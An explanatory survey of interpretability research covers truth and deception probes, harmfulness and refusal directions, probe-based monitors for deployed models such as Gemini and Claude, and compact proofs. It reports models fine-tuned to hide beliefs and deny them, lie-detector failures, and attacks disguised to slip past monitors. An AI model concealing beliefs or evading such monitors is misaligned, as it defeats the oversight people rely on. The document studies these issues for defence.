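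These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. That depends on which features are most prominent in the activations. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance on the reviews. Many CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

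A direction that only detects "Banana" couldn't produce this result. Both versions of a question end in the same word, so p⁺ and p⁻ would be equal and the loss would be high. CCS must have found a direction that detects a combination, such as "positive with Banana, or negative with Shed". Superposition may make this problem worse, because a linear probe can build such combinations from the pairwise ANDs that Hänni and colleagues found even in wide random layers. Such a layer would contain many consistent features that CCS could find but that are unrelated to knowledge.

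In the next, more realistic experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The unsupervised methods learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt explained Alice's views only in general terms, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the questions those views affected. A model that imitates the writing of many people has to represent what they think, and their beliefs are as consistent as its own.

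According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), CCS implicitly assumes that knowledge is the most salient feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. Labels make this assumption unnecessary, but only for questions people can already answer.

### Truth directions and the word "not"

Training a probe on labeled statements doesn't guarantee that it detects truth either. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's supervised probes failed on statements containing "not". The probes had probably learned something that merely correlated with truth in their training data.

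*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) examined what a probe might detect instead of truth. It used simple statements that the Llama 2 models were very likely to understand, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", along with negated versions, comparisons of numbers and translations of Spanish words. Paris and France are as closely associated in "Paris is not in France" as in "Paris is in France", but only the second statement is true. A probe that detects close association would therefore be right on ordinary statements and wrong on negated ones. A probe that detects how probable a statement's text is would tend to make similar errors. The truth of the ordinary city statements had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the largest model gave them, but the correlation was −0.63 for the negated ones.

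Probes generalised better when trained on statements together with their negations, and scale also helped. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter model both separated in the same direction. In both models, probes trained on these comparisons classified statements about Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, although comparisons and translations have little in common.

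Marks and Tegmark also added the directions to the activations for false translations and subtracted them for true ones, then measured how far the model's judgement moved. A score of 1 means the model judged false statements true as confidently as it normally judges true ones, or the reverse. Trained on city statements and their negations, the difference in means scored 0.85 for false statements and 0.97 for true ones in the 13-billion-parameter model, while logistic regression scored 0.33 and 0.52. But a difference-in-means direction trained only to separate likely from unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, so a direction can change a model's judgement of truth even if it doesn't represent truth.

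These experiments measured truth using easy statements, chosen so that truth and the model's belief would almost always agree. They can't distinguish what is true from what is commonly believed, and Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude deception. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe one way a truth direction could arise. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model that detects whether a text is accurate can better predict the rest of it. Their one-layer transformer first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false along a line. A direction learned for this reason tracks the reliability of a text, whoever wrote it, and doesn't necessarily track the model's own honesty.

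### From truth to honesty

Zou and colleagues used LAT to look for both truthfulness and honesty. For truthfulness, they tested Llama 2 chat models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They compared three ways of choosing an answer. The standard method takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as text. The second prompts the model to rate how true each answer is, and the third scores each answer by projecting the model's activations onto a truthfulness direction.

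| Model size | Most probable answer | Asking about each answer | Truthfulness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

They concluded that the models often know the right answer and are dishonest when they don't give it. The results only partly support this. A model can assign high probability to a familiar misconception as text even if it would reject the misconception when asked. Asking the largest model directly closes about three quarters of the gap between the standard test and the best direction. Asking the smallest model closes almost none of the gap, so for that model the direction provides information that this way of asking misses.

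Zou and colleagues found their honesty direction from paired instructions to be honest or dishonest, and it identified which instruction the model had been given in new examples with over 90% accuracy. This test measures whether the model is following an instruction to lie, which may differ from lying on its own initiative. They also tried scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to, but presented these as individual examples.

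In one scenario, a student with a D− has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and must report the grade. The model's answer gave the D− but added that it might be tempting to lie and "say that I did better". The detector flagged this phrase although the answer was honest. It also flagged hallucinations, which aren't lies if the model believes them. Zou and colleagues take the flagged phrase as a sign that the detector picks up thoughts about lying, but a detector for the topic of dishonesty would behave the same way.

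Changing the activations produced stronger evidence that these directions matter. For each input, the researchers computed the difference between the activations under a truthful and an untruthful instruction, then added it to the model's own activations. This raised the 13-billion-parameter model's standard TruthfulQA score from 35.9% to 54.0%, although asking for truthful answers in the prompt had not helped. The score measures whether answers are true, so the experiment shows that the model's answers became more accurate, and greater honesty is only one possible reason.

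### Deception probes

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported much better results in 2025. They trained a linear probe on true and false facts paired with prompts that encouraged honesty or deception, and averaged its score over the tokens of each response. They set the threshold to flag 1% of responses to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. At that false-positive rate, they reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses.

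In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute report that the figure did not replicate. The released code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across responses, instead of from each response's average. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive responses in a roleplaying dataset. Whether that is good enough depends on how common lies are. If one response in 1,000 is a lie, 100,000 responses contain 100 lies. The probe would catch about 73 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

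Other tests gave worse results. Liars' Bench, by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains both lies that models were prompted to tell and lies they learned through fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues say that detectors performed close to chance in many of its settings, and also cite poor results for a similar probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A low score can mean either that the probe missed a lie or that there was no lie to detect. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on Liars' Bench transcripts. It counts a reply as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model got wrong a statement that it gets right when not told to deceive. This definition assumes that the model's belief is the same under both prompts.

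### The lack of known lies

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, all at Google DeepMind, think the main obstacle is a shortage of examples that researchers can confidently label as deception. For instance, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned only an automatic response to the name. To show that it is trying to mislead Alice, researchers would have to check whether its behaviour changes with what Alice already believes.

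Roleplay is another problem. In one test, a prompt casts the model as a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but added descriptions of its posture and gaze, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, but a single request to stop roleplaying almost always ended the fictional personas. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may therefore be false but honest, in which case a detector should not flag it.

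Such problems can be hard to notice, as in an early version of one Liars' Bench test. A user says that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about viruses will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. The model seems to have been combining a refusal with the required format. Kretschmar and colleagues have since made the test less heavy-handed.

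Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by using only cases where the model writes out its intention to deceive before answering. But a probe trained on such cases may learn to detect text about deception, and it would have no examples of lies that the model doesn't spell out. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether detectors work on strategic deception, not that the detectors will fail.

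### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues tried to build a better test. They fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen to produce 13 models that have hidden beliefs or habits and deny them when asked. One of these models believes that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form when translating the user's sentence "I was very pleased" into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

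To check that the models held these beliefs, Cooney and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and gave them new tasks where the beliefs would matter. Models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of these tasks for one version of Qwen and 78% for the other. This is better evidence than most earlier tests had, but it has a built-in bias, because showing that a model secretly holds a belief is already a kind of lie detection. The test can therefore only include lies that some method can detect.

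The Apollo probe was compared with two other detectors. For the first, the model is asked "Did you lie?" and the detector reads the activation where the model answers yes or no. The second uses patterns in the probabilities the model assigns to answers to 50 unrelated questions. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, not on the threshold. The columns for prompted lies cover trivia questions that the model was prompted to answer falsely.

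| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is almost at chance, but it still ranks lies above honest answers clearly more often than chance. Much of its failure must therefore come from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set using ordinary responses and which no longer separates lies from honest answers. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the tested model's belief.

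They also tested the detectors on prompted lies from 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All the detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. This is encouraging, but they didn't test whether the trend also holds for trained lies. They conclude that current detectors may help as one part of an audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

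### Why the probes fail

A failed test is not evidence about how the model represents honesty if the labels are wrong. With correct labels, the test may have failed because the training data were confounded, because honesty is not a single direction, or because superposition causes unrelated features to interfere with the reading.

The most direct evidence is for confounded data, because adding negated statements to the training data improved truth probes. Transfer to new topics isn't enough to rule out a confound. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the prompts for lying followed the same template in every subject, so the probe may have learned the template, as the paper acknowledges. The remedy is to vary how the lies are produced, for example by training on instructed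 lies and testing on lies that the model has an incentive to tell.

If honesty has several directions, a probe may work on every kind of lie in its training data and still miss others. Suppose false facts and denied secrets are represented by two perpendicular directions, each of length one. A probe trained only on false facts gives denied secrets a score of 0. If the probe is trained equally on both kinds, its direction is halfway between theirs and it gives each a score of 0.71, which looks like a single honesty direction. But it still gives 0 to a third kind of lie that is perpendicular to both. Researchers therefore need to leave one kind of lie out of the training data at a time and check whether the probe still detects that kind.

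Some of Cooney and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The Apollo probe was close to chance on denials about the user's gender even when a prompt, not fine-tuning, produced them, while the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. More varied training data lowered the Apollo probe's median score on prompted lies from 0.84 to 0.81, though it helped on some models. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) sets out competing predictions for Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Deception might correspond to one direction, a subspace of several directions, or a cone, meaning a range of directions that point roughly the same way. The probes might also be detecting something other than deception, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token.

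To detect interference from superposition, researchers could take an unrelated concept that raises the probe's score and retrain the probe on data where that concept is equally common in lies and honest answers. If the effect disappears, the original data was confounded. If it remains, and grows with both the strength of the concept and the overlap between its direction and the probe's, interference is the likely cause, and a covariance correction should reduce it. Interference could also explain why the Apollo probe's threshold failed while its ranking still partly worked, since a feature present in all of a model's responses would shift their scores together. But fine-tuning could shift the scores for other reasons, so researchers would have to find the feature and show that changing it moves the scores back.

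## What readings of harmfulness have shown

Researchers can label harmful requests more confidently than lies, because they can judge a request without knowing what the model believes. But chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, so harmfulness and refusal usually occur together, and a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests may track either one. To tell them apart, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

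### Harmfulness and refusal

In 2023, Zou and colleagues applied LAT to the open chat model Vicuna-13B, using 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. The resulting direction classified over 90% of new instructions correctly. They then added two jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. One worked about half the time and the other almost always, but accuracy stayed above 90%, so the direction can't have been reflecting refusal alone. It may still have been reflecting topic or style, since the harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets.

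They also used the direction to strengthen the model's response to harmful instructions. Under the more effective jailbreak, the share of harmful instructions the model refused rose from 16% to 83%, while the share of harmless instructions it answered fell from 98% to 92%. The direction can therefore influence refusal, but it might trigger refusal directly, without changing how the model classifies the instruction.

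Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate harmfulness from refusal in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat model's prompt template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the instruction. Attention gives both positions access to the whole instruction.

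At each position and layer, they averaged the activations over harmful instructions that the model refused (μ_H) and over harmless ones that it answered (μ_A). They scored a new activation h by

s = cos(h, μ_H) − cos(h, μ_A),

where cos is cosine similarity. A positive score means that h is closer to the refused harmful instructions. At the last token of the instruction, the average score followed harmfulness, even for instructions that the model had wrongly answered or refused. At the last token of the template, it followed refusal instead.

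The difference-in-means directions from the two positions also differed, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless instructions, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task that would separate their effects. They added a question to each instruction that asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

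The "Certainly" answers are strong evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, because a push towards refusal wouldn't produce them. The "No" answers are weaker evidence about the refusal direction, since a push towards refusal could produce "No" whatever the model's judgement was.

Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning models to answer harmful requests barely changed their harmfulness scores. They therefore built a detector, Latent Guard, which averages the score over all layers and flags an instruction if the average is positive. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The table compares its accuracy with that of Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to detect unsafe text, on instructions the chat models had handled wrongly.

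| Chat model | Harmful but answered: Latent Guard | Harmful but answered: Llama Guard 3 | Harmless but refused: Latent Guard | Harmless but refused: Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.9% | 45.5% | 100% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3% | 37.3% | 78.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.6% | 59.4% | 91.6% | 50.0% |

Latent Guard did better in five of the six comparisons, but it missed over 40% of the harmful instructions that Llama 3 and Qwen2 had answered. In many of these cases, the model may not have represented the harm, or may have represented it in a way that this score cannot detect.

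### One direction or several

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction controls refusal. As *Minionese* (2026) summarises their evidence, adding the direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppresses refusal of harmful ones.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, disagree. They used gradient descent to search for directions with these effects and found whole cones of them, with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every direction of the form

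r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with all λᵢ ≥ 0,

where the bᵢ are perpendicular to each other.

Perpendicular directions can have the same effect through a single mechanism, so finding them doesn't show that there are several mechanisms. Suppose refusal depends only on a direction v, and u is perpendicular to v. Then (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2 are perpendicular to each other, but adding either one raises the reading along v by 0.71. Perpendicular directions can also affect each other through later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore call two directions independent only if intervening on one leaves the other unaffected across layers. They found several refusal directions that met this standard.

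Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, take a position between these two. They computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, including refusals of harmful requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't perform. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on whether the model refused, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing information.

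These results would be consistent with each other if each direction were the sum of a shared part and an equally long part of its own, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. Any two directions would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and adding any of them would raise the shared part by the same amount. Using SAEs, Joad and colleagues found a core of latents common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to a topic or style, which supports this explanation.

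The same question arises for harmfulness, and the answer affects how well a linear probe will work. Suppose a probe is trained on one category of harm, such as weapons, and scores a typical example of that category at 1. The table shows what each picture predicts for a category it was not trained on.

| How the model represents harm | Score on the new category |
|---|---|
| One direction for all categories | 1 |
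| A shared part plus an equal part for each category | 0.5 |
| A perpendicular direction for each category | 0 |

If harmless requests score about 0, a probe in the middle row still ranks requests from the new category above them, but would miss those requests at a threshold of 0.7. As with different kinds of lie, training on every category helps even in the bottom row, although the margin shrinks.

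Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between kinds of risk more than refusal directions do, so a harmfulness probe probably needs examples of many kinds of harm. A cone of refusal directions is less relevant and doesn't settle which row is right, because it shows which changes to activations affect later layers, while a probe depends on the activations that real requests produce.

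### Cheap monitors for deployed models

AI companies want to detect harmful requests because training models to refuse them isn't reliable enough. One option is to run a separate language model as a classifier. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model and raised its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations.

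A probe needs much less computation than a separate model because it uses activations that the monitored model has already computed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

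*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, measured how much accuracy is lost in making this saving. They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. Their better probes outperformed a separate classifier that used about 2% as much compute as the model it guarded, but did worse than one that used about 9%. A classifier made by retraining only the model's last layer did about as well as a separate classifier that used 25%. The people who wrote the test attacks were targeting other systems, so the study doesn't show how well these detectors withstand attacks aimed at them.

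The simplest probe, which averages the activations over all tokens, did worse than even the smallest separate classifier. In a long prompt, a short harmful passage hardly affects the average. If 20 tokens out of 900,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.00002. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead used the highest value of a moving average that gives the newest token half the weight. Five tokens in a row that score 1 bring this to 0.97.

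In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this and other designs at Google DeepMind. They used the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their long prompts placed a request among large amounts of code, and the harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. They set each probe's threshold on separate data, counting a false alarm on ordinary requests as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

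| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe with windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
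| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Taking the highest moving average prevented missed attacks but caused false alarms, because random fluctuations are much more likely to cross the threshold somewhere in a long prompt. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it still averages over the whole prompt and missed most long attacks. A windowed version computes this weighted average over every ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. It did well on long prompts after training only on short ones. Training on long prompts also worked but took 22 times as much compute.

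Kramár and colleagues estimate that the windowed probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model. Its overall weighted error was 2.6%, and Flash's was 2.0%. Using the probe but sending Flash the 8% of requests on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, though the uncertainty was large. Both missed 8.6% of undisguised short attacks. When a language model disguised the attacks, the windowed probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. Google has since put probes informed by this work into user-facing versions of Gemini.

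Anthropic's newer system also combines a probe with a language model, but it monitors replies as the model writes them. This makes training harder, because the labels apply to whole conversations and a harmful conversation may begin just like a harmless one. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on the shared opening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead weight the loss at token t by

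wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ),

where zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens. Tokens that score as harmless then count for little, so the probe can treat the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily.

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combined the two scores. This works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the additional computation at about 1%.

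The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare this with the earlier figure of 0.38%, but their table gives 0.073% for the older system and just under 0.04% for two intermediate systems that use more compute. The reduction in false alarms is therefore much less clear than the saving in compute.

Paid attackers also made about 198,000 attempts to break the system. They found one serious weakness, and no method that worked on all eight test questions. The same number of attempts would have found about four serious weaknesses at the older system's rate, and about two at the intermediate systems' rates. These counts are so small that they are only weak evidence that the new system is more robust, but they do suggest that the large reduction in computation didn't make it much less robust.

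### What a monitor can't tell its user

A monitor only has to score harmful requests above harmless ones in the traffic it receives, and developers can measure how well it does this without knowing how it works. Kramár and colleagues generated about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to modify a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Late in the search, the best programs contained comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The researchers found these hard to understand, but one of the resulting probes was among the most accurate they tested.

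A measured error rate applies only to data like the test data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests were over 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. It concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns. Unless developers know what a probe responds to, they can't predict which new inputs will make it fail.

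Harmfulness probes probably respond partly to the topic of a request. Kramár and colleagues' windowed probe flagged 6.7% of harmless requests about computer security, almost ten times its rate for ordinary short prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of the same requests, so the problem isn't limited to probes. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

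The best test uses closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests whether a probe's scores and its original threshold still work on such pairs, and compares the probe with classifiers that use only word frequencies. Its subtitle calls probes "risk detectors, not context adjudicators". The paper also cites a study of regulatory compliance in which probes and language-model classifiers often picked up general signs of a violation but failed to apply a given rule to the case.

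A user can't tell from a high harmfulness score whether a request is harmful or merely concerns a dangerous subject, and a low score may mean only that the training data contained nothing similar. Even an accurate score doesn't show whether the model will refuse. Zhao and colleagues can read harmfulness and refusal separately, but explaining why a model answers a request it represents as harmful would require tracing how one affects the other.

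## Why noise in the weights limits proofs, and what might replace them

A compact proof guarantees a minimum level of model performance without testing every input. To write one, researchers replace the weight matrices with simpler versions based on their explanation of the model, work out what the simpler model does, and bound the effect of everything they left out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this leftover part structureless noise when they know no short description of it. This noise was their main obstacle to shorter proofs about small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers.

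### How small errors add up

Researchers don't know how the leftover terms combine, so a valid proof has to cover the worst combination. Suppose n leftover terms affect an output, and each is 0.01 or −0.01. If they all have the same sign, the magnitude of their total is 0.01n. If their signs are random, most of them cancel and the magnitude is typically about 0.01√n. With 10,000 terms, the worst case is 100 and the typical magnitude is about 1.

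The gap widens with each layer. Suppose a vector of 256 ones passes in sequence through several 256×256 matrices whose entries are randomly 0.01 or −0.01.

| Number of matrices | Typical size of an output | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 0.00066 | 43 |

The actual noise shrinks to almost zero, but a proof that uses only the size of the entries has to allow for an error of 43. Each matrix widens the gap between the actual error and the bound by a factor of √256, or 16. Researchers could tighten the bound by measuring more about each matrix, or find the exact error by multiplying the matrices together, but doing so takes the computation that the proof was supposed to save.

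Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with their models' attention scores. The scores come from a product of matrices that is almost rank one. Its strongest part, which directs attention to larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so the explanation leaves out very little of the product. But when they simplified the matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting accuracy guarantee was trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

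### What the noise contains

Superposition would produce some of this noise. The models have 64 possible numbers but only 32 dimensions, so they can't copy every number to the output without overlap. If a model divided the dimensions evenly among the numbers and read each number back along its own direction, the reading for the correct number would be 0.5, and the readings for the other 63 would typically be about 0.06 above or below zero. Explaining the model as copying the number leaves these small readings in the remainder.

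This kind of interference comes from the directions the model uses. But m features have about m²/2 pairwise overlaps, so knowing the cause doesn't necessarily give a shorter proof.

The remainder may also contain real mechanisms that nobody has found, because researchers call it noise only when they lack a better description. One way to look for them would be to compare training runs, since in the toy models of Olah and colleagues the real connections recurred across runs while the interference weights didn't. Another way is to look for a description of the remainder that tightens the bound.

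### Modular addition as numerical integration

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of proof to an MLP layer. Their networks add two numbers modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles, but had either treated the MLP as a black box or tested it on every input.

Each of the MLP's 512 neurons responds mainly to one frequency k and has its own phase φᵢ. For inputs a and b, its activation is proportional to ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)], leaving aside a factor that depends on a − b. The neuron adds this activation, multiplied by cos(kc + 2φᵢ), to the score of each possible answer c. The phases are spread fairly evenly around a circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

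∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle of the area under the curve.

The proof bounds the error of these rectangles. Yip and colleagues first separate out a linear part. The remaining curve has a slope of at most 2, so it differs from a rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the phase of that rectangle's neuron. Adding up these errors takes one step per neuron and covers every input at once.

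For the four frequencies in Yip and colleagues' main model, the proof guarantees a relative error of at most 0.48 to 0.70, while the actual error is 0.03 to 0.05. They count any bound below 1 as informative, but a naive bound gives 0.85. Across other training runs, the median bound was 0.40 where their explanation fitted well. The bounds are loose partly because some rectangles are too high and others too low, and the team found no efficient way to prove how much these errors cancel. The bounds also concern the accuracy of the integral, not the share of sums the network gets right.

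Their analysis also explained why networks thought to use the "pizza" algorithm produce scores closer to those of another algorithm, the "clock". The clock's scores are proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)). The pizza's scores are the same but multiplied by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, so they barely distinguish between answers when this factor is near zero. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the networks' scores, and the pizza formula only 86%. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which raises the correct answer's score where the pizza's factor vanishes. The networks therefore use the pizza with a correction that makes their scores look like the clock's. This finding came from working out what the MLP does, not from the bound itself.

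### Failed proofs for group operations

Failed proofs were more informative in Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. The team trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The 120 possible rearrangements give 14,400 input pairs. Earlier researchers had published two conflicting explanations of such networks. One was that the networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. The other was that each neuron treats certain sets of rearrangements alike, such as all those that move a given object to a given place.

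Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a more specific pattern that explains observations from both. The neurons' weights are built from a small set of vectors, and any rearrangement only reorders these vectors. In the simplest case there are five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. If a network follows this pattern exactly, its scores depend only on how a possible answer differs from the correct one, so checking a single input is enough. The proof then bounds how far the real network departs from this idealised one.

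On average, these proofs guaranteed 50.4% accuracy and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every input. Proofs based on the second earlier explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. The 50.4% average is misleading because the guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. The researchers found that many of the networks with a 0% guarantee lacked some of the pairs or didn't combine them in the expected way, so part of the apparent noise in those networks was structure that the explanation had missed.

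Experiments that change the activations hadn't exposed the gaps in the earlier explanation. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated them on a network to which that explanation can't apply, the results still appeared to support it. A tight bound is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than these experiments. A bound of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because researchers may have turned a partly correct explanation into a needlessly pessimistic proof.

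Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this dispute to argue that interpretability needs agreed standards for choosing between explanations, and they rate compact proofs as promising. Jaburi worked on both papers, so this isn't independent support.

### Presuming independence

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that helped fund their work, has developed this idea since 2022, when Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu published *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. They treat quantities as independent until someone points out a correlation, then revise the estimate.

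For example, suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent random bits. One unit fires when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and another fires when x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each fires a quarter of the time. From these rates alone, we can prove only that they fire together between 0 and 25% of the time. If we presume the units are independent, we get an estimate of ¼ × ¼, or 6.25%. If we then account for the fact that both units read x₂, the estimate rises to 12.5%, which is exactly right because both fire only when all three bits are 1.

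Applying the same presumption to the four random matrices gives the typical error of 0.00066 instead of the worst case of 43. An argument showing that the signs are correlated would raise the estimate.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a standard for such estimates. It conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network's parameters, that lets an algorithm estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of this but gives an example. If an algorithm predicts an output of 0 and finds 1 on 100 inputs, it may correct its estimate for those 100, but it can't assume that the other inputs also give 1. The explanation doesn't have to make sense to people,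 which sets this research apart from most interpretability work.

ARC is mainly interested in failures too rare for sampling to find. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Such failures may be almost absent in testing but common after deployment.

### Estimates for random networks

ARC reported in 2025 that it could match sampling on some mathematical problems with random inputs, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. A 2026 ARC paper on neural networks, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues), describes a way to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights without running it on any input.

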